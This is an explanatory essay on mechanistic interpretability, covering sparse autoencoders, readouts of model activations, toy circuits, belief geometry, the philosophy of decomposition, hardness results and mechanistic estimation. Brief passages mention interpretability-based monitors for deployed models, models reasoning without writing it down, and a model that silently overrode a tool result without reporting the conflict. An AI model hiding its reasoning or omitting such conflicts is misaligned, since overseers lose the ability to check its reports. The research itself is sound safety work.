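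Results like these have affected what the large laboratories work on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a progress update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and lowered the priority of SAE research. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the same team was making a broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. Nanda's colleagues included Rajamanoharan, who had helped design the JumpReLU SAE, and Engels, who had studied SAE errors.

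Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, over its earlier aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms. The team had found a full explanation difficult to reach, but was finding it tractable to translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

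Besides difficulty, Lindsey's reasons include the growing ability of models to solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and the need to investigate actual incidents of misbehaviour. Both changes of priority are evidence that complete decompositions were not producing useful results quickly enough, but we can't tell from them whether the obstacle was broadband structure, poor dictionaries or the size of the task.

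### Available information and used information

A successful readout shows that information is available in an activation, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network stores the same number along two perpendicular directions, u and v, and later layers read only v. A probe on u can be perfectly accurate, yet changing the activation along u has no effect on the output. Difference-in-means would give a direction with components along both u and v, and steering along it would change the output only through the v component. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

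An NLA allows such a test because a researcher can edit its description of an activation. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned this word before the model began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the real activation. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced garbled lines. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on the rhyme.

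In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the resulting difference in activations. This made odd answers much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The effect is harder to dismiss as steering simply making a word more likely. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not seem to recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

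A readout that passes a causal test still doesn't show how the network arrived at its answer. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool. To check this, the researchers had to build an attribution graph from sparse features, which traced the reported answer mainly to the earlier calculation.

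## Which non-sparse computations have been explained?

Researchers have explained several computations in which nearly every neuron takes part. In each case, they knew or guessed a structure that described the activations with far fewer numbers than there are neurons. The sample is favourable, since most of the networks are small, researchers chose the tasks because they looked tractable, and most of the codes turned out to be low-rank rather than broadband.

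### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The activity of a typical neuron in its 512-neuron MLP rises and falls in waves as either number increases, so no short list of inputs describes what the neuron responds to.

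The mathematics of the task suggests a better description. Adding modulo 113 is like turning a dial with 113 positions. The network stores a number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets the frequency of the wave. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

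The last weights give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, two wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because no wrong answer is near the peak of all five waves.

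Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the neurons' activations. The matrix from neurons to answers had a rank of about ten, with one sine and one cosine direction for each frequency. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss, while removing them raised the loss above that of random guessing. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

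This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but the representation isn't broadband. Here, "sparse in a Fourier basis" means that the network uses few of the 56 possible frequencies. It uses the same ten directions for every pair of numbers, so the representation is low-rank. The neurons were also useful for the analysis because most of them each matched a single frequency.

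The explanation also holds when a network uses many frequencies, so it applies to broadband codes. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer MLPs trained on this task learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. For addition modulo 113, that means all 56. Each frequency takes two directions, so the code can fill 112 dimensions on every input. If the weights are equal, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −½. The formula is as easy to understand as it is with few frequencies, and there is no need to list which ones the network uses.

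Explaining non-sparse computations requires mathematics that fits the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and extends the approach to other group operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be harder for modular arithmetic in general, because not every operation has a known analytical algorithm.

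Even the addition network had a phase that nobody explained in this way, early in training, when it memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues expected the memorised solution to be spread out over the Fourier basis, but they didn't reverse-engineer it. They explained the solution that remained after weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed the memorised one.

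### One variable for a thousand neurons

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record from the cortex, where single neurons respond to confusing mixtures of stimuli and decisions. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied model networks that behave like this. The input xᵢ to unit i changes over time according to

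dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + Iᵢ

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and Iᵢ is the external input.

Suppose the connection matrix is mnᵀ/N, for two fixed vectors m and n and N units. Then Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N, and the sum becomes

mᵢ × (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

Every unit receives the same number, multiplied by its own mᵢ. Without external input, nothing sustains the activity in directions perpendicular to m, so it decays exponentially. What remains is x = κm, with a single number κ for the whole network. Substituting this into the first equation gives

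dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(κmⱼ)

The N equations for a rank-one recurrent network of N neurons without input reduce to one. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version, in which the number of variables equals the rank of the connectivity matrix plus the number of input patterns. This reduction is exact for networks of any finite size.

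For example, in a network of 1,000 units where each entry of m is +1 or −1 at random and n = 2m, the equation becomes dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. κ = 0 is unstable, and the network settles at κ = 1.915 or κ = −1.915. A network with a million connections therefore stores one bit. All 1,000 units are strongly active in both states and contribute equally, so a sparse description in terms of units is impossible, but κ explains everything the network does.

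Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used the same idea to design networks for simple tasks. To make a network respond to stimulus A but not stimulus B, they set n equal to the input pattern of A and m equal to the output weights. Stimulus A then drives activity along m, which produces the output. Stimulus B is roughly perpendicular to n, so it does not have this effect. Individual units still respond to both stimuli, each in its own way, so sorting them into "A units" and "B units" would not explain how the network works. A rank-two matrix is enough for a harder task in which a context signal determines which stimulus needs a response.

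The designers also added random connections, which bring the networks closer to the broadband case. These connections push activity into the other directions, and if they are strong enough the activity becomes chaotic. The theory describes the activity in those directions only by its statistics, which is enough for the stimulus task because the output averages over many units and the resulting error falls as 1/√N. The designers could treat most of the dimensions as noise because they had added the noise. In a trained network, someone would first have to show that the corresponding activity has no function.

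Training can also produce low-rank solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition learned low-rank connections and used only a few frequencies. However, reducing a network to R variables explains little by itself when R is large. Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-R network can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system if its units fall into enough distinct populations. We can plot the right-hand side of a one-variable equation to see where the network will settle, but reduced equations with 500 variables could describe almost anything.

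### Beliefs about a hidden process

A theory of what the network ought to compute can take the place of hand-picked weights. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated sequences from a process with three hidden states and trained a small transformer to predict the next token. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

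η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one state to another and emitting token x. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The state it arrives in emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the other two tokens 20% of the time. If the three states start out equally likely, observing token A changes their probabilities to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Accounting for a possible move before the next token changes them to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). A second A then changes them to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B changes them to about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

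Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for this pattern in the 64-dimensional residual stream and found a plane where the activations closely matched it. The match also held on held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre.

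In this process, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the pattern might only reflect the probabilities the network has to output anyway. Beliefs and predictions can be distinguished in a second process, where many of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the activations, after projection by the regression, matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The regression had to use all layers together, because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

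A regression shows that beliefs can be read from the activations, but not how the network updates them. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the update for one-layer transformers. Bayes' rule handles tokens one at a time, but attention processes them in parallel, so the attention head starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. In the example above, the correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step further back. The sum gives the first state a probability of 0.75 after two As, when the correct value is 0.73, and 0.93 after a long run of As, when the correct value is 0.82. The MLP then transforms the result into nearly the right shape, but the paper doesn't fully characterise how.

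They also predicted when one attention head would fail. If the process moves to each of the other states with a probability above one third, the corrections have to alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so producing this alternation takes two heads. As predicted, transformers with one head performed worse on such processes, and those with two learned the alternation. Correctly predicting this failure is stronger evidence for the theory than finding a familiar shape in the activations.

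### Many beliefs at once

Natural text would require beliefs about far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied one way to use fewer dimensions, which is to keep separate beliefs about different parts of the data. The researchers ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token. A full joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs about the five processes need only 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance, and each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. When noise made separate beliefs less accurate than a joint one, the networks still went through a stage of using about 10 dimensions during training before they used more.

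Beliefs like these are dense within their own subspaces, because the network represents a belief about each process at every token. Shai and colleagues suggest that this may explain some dense SAE latents. A model that tracked 1,000 such processes would fill 2,000 dimensions at every token. Its activations could well be broadband, but an interpreter could still explain them one plane at a time. No one has shown that a language model works like this.

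The closest attempt is *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), which searched for such triangles in Gemma 2 9B. Levinson grouped SAE latents whose directions lay in a common subspace and found 13 candidate groups. In a true belief triangle, a point's position should predict the next token better than any single latent does. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least one of two sets of activations, and none of three groups of random latents did.

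One group of six latents, which seemed to track grammatical person, also had the highest score when Levinson steered the model between the group's corners. But that score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a random group, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Because the search starts from SAE latents, it would miss any belief that the SAE leaves in its reconstruction error.

### A count on a curve

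In the J-space experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept breaking lines at the right width even after researchers changed its verbal count of the characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows another form the count can take, in a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance.

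A curve is a reasonable compromise because giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while putting them all on a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

To know how much room is left, the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. Some attention heads do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. If both curves were circles, with count c and width v at the angles θc and θv, rotating by θs would make their dot product proportional to

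cos(θ(v − c − s))

This is largest when s characters remain, by the same identity as in modular addition. The real curves are more complicated, but the heads work similarly. Several heads with different offsets narrow down the number of remaining characters.

The model then places this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. In one prompt, the line limit was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. Counting the space, "tin" would bring it to 46 and "aluminum" to 51, so only "aluminum" needs a new line.

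Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the count at the end of this prompt with the average for another count. Making this replacement within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace harmed the prediction of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. These interventions are much better evidence than the shape of the curve, because averages of any gradually changing quantity tend to form smooth curves under PCA.

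T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and two Pythia models had smooth curves, with three dimensions holding at least 94% of the variance of the averages. GPT-2 had a weaker version and predicted at most 20% of the line breaks. These results are correlational, and T-Tech didn't test whether attention heads rotate the curves.

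The count subspace is active at nearly every token, so it is dense in one sense, but the count also has a sparse description. Ten latents from a large dictionary cover the range of counts. Each is active over part of that range, and two or three of them reproduce the position on the curve for any one count. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the latents as equivalent descriptions of one object. The curve is simpler because it replaces many interactions between latents with a rotation.

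### A memory in which every coordinate serves every item

A code can also be dense by design. In the 1990s, Tony Plate developed holographic reduced representations, which store combinations of items in a single vector of fixed length. Both this method and Pentti Kanerva's hyperdimensional computing rely on the fact that any two long random vectors are almost perpendicular.

Take vectors with 1,000 coordinates and store ten key-value pairs. Each key kᵢ is a random vector of entries +1 and −1. Each value vᵢ has random entries of +1/√1000 and −1/√1000, so its length is 1. The memory is the sum of the elementwise products:

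s = k₁⊙v₁ + k₂⊙v₂ + … + k₁₀⊙v₁₀

To look up the first value, multiply s by k₁. Every entry of k₁ squared is 1, so

k₁⊙s = v₁ + nine random-looking vectors of length 1

The dot product of this with v₁ is 1 plus nine random terms, each with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, which together have a standard deviation of √(9/1000), or about 0.095. A value that isn't in the memory scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Among 1,000 possible values, the highest-scoring wrong one typically reaches about 0.3, so the lookup almost never fails.

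Every coordinate helps store every pair. If we set half of the coordinates to zero, the lookup still works, because the correct value scores 0.5 instead of 1 and wrong values score 0, give or take 0.07. Ablating coordinates one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. The vector also looks like noise, with a participation ratio of about 360, compared with about 330 for a Gaussian vector of the same length.

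Nevertheless, s is sparse in the right dictionary. With 1,000 keys and 1,000 values there are a million possible products, and s is the sum of ten of them. An SAE with a direction for each product could find the ten with a simple threshold, since even the highest-scoring absent product would typically score only about 0.5. Laboratories have trained larger dictionaries, but if all pairs are equally common, each appears in only one vector in 100,000, which makes the directions hard to learn. If each item combined three vectors, each from its own list of 1,000, the dictionary would need a billion entries.

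Someone who knows the rule needs only the 2,000 keys and values, or two million numbers, whereas the full dictionary of pairs has a billion. The explanation is short because the million directions are all products of these 2,000 vectors, and it would stay short even if the dictionary became too large to build. In this sense, known structure can replace sparsity. But with 100 pairs in the same 1,000 dimensions, the best wrong value scores about as high as the right one. People also designed this code, so it isn't evidence that trained networks use anything like it.

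### Finding the structure without knowing it first

In each of these cases, someone had a good idea of what to look for.

| Case | Dimensions in use | Structure | Where the structure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | about 10 | rotations | mathematics of the task |
| Low-rank recurrent network | 1 for each rank and input pattern | equations for a few variables | weights chosen by hand |
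| Beliefs about a hidden process | 2 for each three-state process | Bayes' rule | known source of the data |
| Character count | about 6 | rotation of curves | sparse latents, then labelled counts |
| Key-value memory | all 1,000 | products of keys and values | design of the code |

Only the key-value memory uses its whole space. For the others, the hard part was finding a small subspace and the right variables for it. Methods for fitting subspaces can help find the subspace, but they don't give the variables.

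The character count is the only one of these explanations that comes from a large language model. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to probe for the relevant quantities and exchange activations between prompts, without looking at an attribution graph of sparse latents. They made little progress, and later concluded that they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Looking at the latents showed them which quantities to study. They add that the geometric method takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for continuous variables that are already known, such as a count. They found no comparable procedure for concepts that can't be placed on a scale.

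## Does non-sparse computation resist mechanistic explanation in principle?

In all of those cases, researchers had a structure to look for. One could accept every one of them and still doubt that a network without such a structure has a mechanistic explanation at all. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into separable parts and shows how they jointly produce its behaviour.
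2. A neural network has separable parts only if some privileged basis makes its activations sparse.
3. Some networks have no such basis.
4. Those networks therefore have no mechanistic explanation.

The argument is valid, but its weakest premise is that separable parts require sparse activations. Nobody has shown that a trained language model lacks a sparse basis, though the argument would still matter if it applied only to the part of a network that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained.

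### Separable parts without sparse activity

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how biologists look for mechanisms by splitting a task into subtasks (decomposition) and assigning each subtask to a physical component (localisation). *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) applies this account to AI and concludes that a system is more mechanistically interpretable the more it supports localisation.

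Parts don't have to be fully independent. Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per degree of difference, and between cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 0.01. A temperature difference within a room then decays at a rate of 2.02, and a difference between the two rooms' averages decays at 0.04, about fifty times more slowly. We can therefore study each room alone over short periods and need only the room averages over long ones.

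A system can have separate parts without sparse activity. If small heaters in every cubicle fluctuate at random, all four temperatures vary all the time and can have Gaussian distributions. The rooms are still separate parts because the interactions between them are weak. Similarly, a network could keep separate beliefs about a thousand processes, and each belief could be active at every token while hardly affecting the others.

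Near-decomposability can also fail, and gradient descent doesn't directly favour weak interactions. Simon suspected that complex systems without this kind of hierarchy might be largely beyond our understanding. Other philosophers are less pessimistic. Bechtel and Richardson discussed connectionist networks (the neural networks of their day) as systems in which no component performs a recognisable subtask and the behaviour depends on how the components are organised. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in 2013 that some explanations in neuroscience use dynamical equations or network statistics without decomposing the system or localising its functions. They accepted these as explanations, but not mechanistic ones. On their view, the single equation for a rank-one recurrent network explains its behaviour even though no unit has a distinct function.

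The parts probably don't have to be unique, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the search for "the One True Decomposition". A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. The paper proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, a larger SAE splitting one latent into several needn't be a problem. But many acceptable decompositions don't help if all of them are too long to use.

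### The dispute over distributed representations

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about much the same problem around 1990. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky proposed that a network's units represent features finer than concepts, and that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units. On this view, precise laws exist only at the level of units, and any description in terms of concepts is approximate.

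In an example from the same period, Smolensky subtracted the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. This is difference-in-means with one example of each class. The result includes details such as brown liquid touching porcelain, so starting with a can of coffee would give a different pattern. The patterns for coffee resemble one another, but no single direction represents coffee in every context.

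In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued for a more radical conclusion. If human memory works like the networks they trained, they said, it contains no beliefs in the ordinary sense, in which a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, or act on one and not another. They trained a network with four hidden units to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true, and another to judge the same 16 and one more. The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no particular weight or unit stored the extra proposition.

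Tim van Gelder's *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991) described the extreme case, in which every item uses all of the same resources. He called this superposition, but he meant something stronger than interpretability researchers do.

Sharing every weight doesn't stop two items from being separable, though. Suppose the inputs x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and x₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) stand for two propositions, and one linear unit has the weights

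w = (3x₁ + x₂)/4 = (1, ½, 1, ½)

The unit gives the two propositions scores of 3 and 1, and every weight contributes to both. Subtracting x₂/4 from the weights changes all four of them, lowers the second score to 0 and leaves the first at 3. The separable parts are vectors of weights instead of individual weights. With nonlinear hidden units, it may not be possible to remove one proposition without affecting the other.

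Andy Clark replied to Ramsey, Stich and Garon that they had looked for beliefs at too low a level. He pointed to NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech. No single hidden unit separated vowels from consonants, but a cluster analysis of the hidden activations did. In 1990, a critic could answer that the clusters were only the analyst's summary and did nothing in the network, but interventions can now test that objection. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations gave good evidence that the direction for a concept has a causal role of its own, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge stored in the weights is equally separable.

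Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing a representation's content from its vehicle, the internal state that carries that content. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's networks had clear contents, since one could query the networks about each proposition, but there was no obvious vehicle for each one.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith raised a related objection to current interpretability research in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguished the weak claim that networks represent some features as directions from the strong claim that a network's computation consists entirely of such features and the connections between them. Good evidence for the weak claim, such as successful steering, doesn't establish the strong one.

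Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a programmer who says that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is accurate and useful, but no line of the program contains this preference. The preference is tacit, meaning it results from how the program works as a whole.

A chess program's preference for bringing its queen out early may have a simple mechanistic explanation even if no feature represents that preference. Suppose the program awards a point for every square its pieces attack. Bringing out the queen gains more points than most other opening moves, so the program tends to do it. The example therefore counts against explanations that list only features, but not against mechanistic explanation in general.

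Reconstruction accuracy may also be a limited test of an SAE. If a network's disposition lies entirely in how its weights process activations, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no latent for that disposition.

### Axes from the nonlinearity and the weights

A network's next operation can single out axes that the statistics of a Gaussian population can't. Suppose a layer applies a ReLU to each of 256 independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Each output is zero half the time and has a skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of 1.64. Along a random direction, the skewness of the outputs is only about 0.02.

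Recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, shows that these axes matter even in a network that has learned nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, predict the average output of an MLP with random weights by calculating statistics of the activations layer by layer. If two neurons have standard Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

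ρ/4 + 0.08ρ² + …

In a layer of 256 neurons, ρ is typically around 1/16 for two different neurons, and the first term alone is accurate to about 2%. For a neuron paired with itself, ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.34. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues calculate each neuron's own statistics separately. When they left out this correction and a smaller one, their prediction error stopped falling with width.

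Later weights can also select axes, by amplifying some directions more than others. But neither method makes the axes sparse, so we can have good reasons to prefer certain axes even when the network uses thousands of them for every input. We would then know what the parts are, but there would be too many to interpret.

### The cost of a description

We can measure this difficulty in bits. Suppose an SAE with 65,536 latents uses 64 of them for an activation with 2,304 dimensions and leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. Naming the 64 latents takes about 730 bits, and giving each a value to four bits takes another 256, for a total of nearly 1,000. If the activation were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, information theory sets a minimum for any code with the same error:

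2,304 × ½ log₂(1/0.15) ≈ 3,150 bits

The sparse code also needs its dictionary, which has 151 million numbers. At eight bits per number, the code saves enough bits to offset the dictionary after roughly half a million tokens. For a human reader, the advantage is greater than a factor of three, because someone who has studied a latent once can reuse its label whenever that latent appears.

A dense code has a short description only if a rule generates it. The digits of π pass statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program prints them. Similarly, one formula describes modular addition with all 56 frequencies, and a key-value memory can be described by its keys, its values and the rule for combining them. But no general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data, so a failed search doesn't show that no rule exists.

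Some interpretability researchers have made short descriptions an explicit goal. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* looks for parts of the weights that minimise the length of the description of what the network does on each input. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a condition under which reducing the complexity of a representation is guaranteed to improve the explanation.

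Description length can be the wrong measure of how hard something is to explain when part of the data is noise. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* makes this point with the concept of sophistication, which counts only the bits that describe structure. A random string has no short exact description, but "it's random" covers everything important about it. If later layers average away a dense component, we can explain that component just as briefly.

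A dense component therefore resists explanation only if the network uses it and no short rule generates it. Sparse networks can have the same problem. If a model has memorised a million unrelated telephone numbers, no complete explanation of its answers can be much shorter than the list, however sparse its activations are.

### What the hardness results cover

An explanation might exist but take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for MLPs. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. They proved that many questions of this kind are intractable, and that many remain so even if an approximate answer is enough.

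A small example shows why finding the smallest circuit in a network can be hard. Each neuron in the first layer represents a possible hospital site, and each neuron in the second represents a town. A town's neuron is active if the neuron for at least one hospital within reach is active, and the output neuron is active if every town's neuron is. When all the hospital neurons are active, the smallest circuit that preserves the output contains the smallest set of hospitals that serves every town. Finding that set is a standard NP-hard problem, and an efficient algorithm for finding the smallest circuit in every network would also solve it.

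*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar result for inputs instead of circuits. It considers the problem of finding a small set of input variables that is enough to determine a network's decision with a given probability. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is reasonably close to the minimum.

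These theorems don't show that non-sparse computation resists mechanistic explanation in principle. They concern how hard it is to find a small circuit, not whether one exists, and they apply to sparse and dense activations alike. They also concern algorithms that must work on every network, including ones built to encode a hard puzzle. Training might produce networks that are much easier to analyse, though nobody has proved that it does. An interpreter also seldom needs the smallest circuit. One can remove neurons in some fixed order until the output changes, then put the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues show that a circuit like this, which contains at least one indispensable neuron, is easy to find, though it may be far larger than necessary.

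Cryptography suggests a more general barrier. Most cryptographers believe one can obfuscate a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would fail on weights obfuscated this way, and plans to watch structure form during training instead of searching for it in the finished weights. Obfuscated weights are another worst case, since ordinary training doesn't deliberately obfuscate a network.

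*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether the latents of existing SAEs and transcoders stay the same when a sentence is reworded. After one word was replaced with a synonym chosen to disrupt the latents, about 11 of the 20 most active latents in GPT-2's SAEs remained in the top 20 in an average layer. For Gemma 2 2B, about 18 did. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the numbers fell to about 5 for GPT-2 and 14 for Gemma. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that explanation is impossible.

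Some of this instability probably comes from the models. The single-word changes altered GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time, and replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can easily change a sentence's meaning. It would help to know how much the raw activations changed.

Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to prove an upper limit on an SAE's error for every activation in a region around a given text. Training the SAE to lower this limit reduced it by about 90% in a GPT-2 layer. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active latents were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. This is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on those latents, but a different dictionary might do better.

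### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC is trying to explain networks without looking for features. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, derived from the model's structure without generalising from examples. ARC used to call such an estimate a heuristic explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea. Suppose a rough analysis of a function of 20 bits suggests that its average output is 0, but the function outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that we try. An estimator based on sampling would return an average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because we have checked only those hundred inputs and have no structural reason to expect the others to give 1 as well. To justify an answer of 1, it needs an explanation of why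 the function always outputs 1.

Knowing the structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a probability. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes a few million samples, while observing the catastrophe once would take about 10¹⁸.

Wu and colleagues' method for random MLPs, cumulant propagation, is the most developed example. Cumulants are statistics of a distribution. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The method has four steps:

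1. Start with the cumulants of the Gaussian inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix, transform the cumulants by a formula.
3. At each activation function, approximate the new cumulants and drop those above a chosen order K.
4. At the end, return the estimated mean of the output.

The method doesn't require running the network on any input. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that when the required accuracy is high enough, the best version needs less computation than random sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random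 MLPs* adds that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. For events with a probability of around two in a million, its typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost certainly not include such an event.

These results are the clearest evidence that some mechanistic analysis is possible without sparse features. The weights are random, so there are no learned features, but one can still derive the network's average output over Gaussian inputs from the weights. However, the accuracy guarantees depend on the weights being random. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and an estimator would need information about which ones to track. ARC has reported substantial progress on two-layer MLPs whose second layer is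 trained, but not a complete solution.

### A small network that nobody fully understands

The networks in *AlgZoo* show how hard the next step may be. The ones discussed here read a sequence of numbers and must output the position of the second largest. ARC measures how well it understands a network by counting the bits of surprise that remain. Checking a sign, for example, adds one bit because the sign could have been positive or negative. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the model.

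ARC's explanation of a network with 10 parameters takes about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 from comparing coefficients, and 22 from two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048. ARC considers this a full understanding, and believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters.

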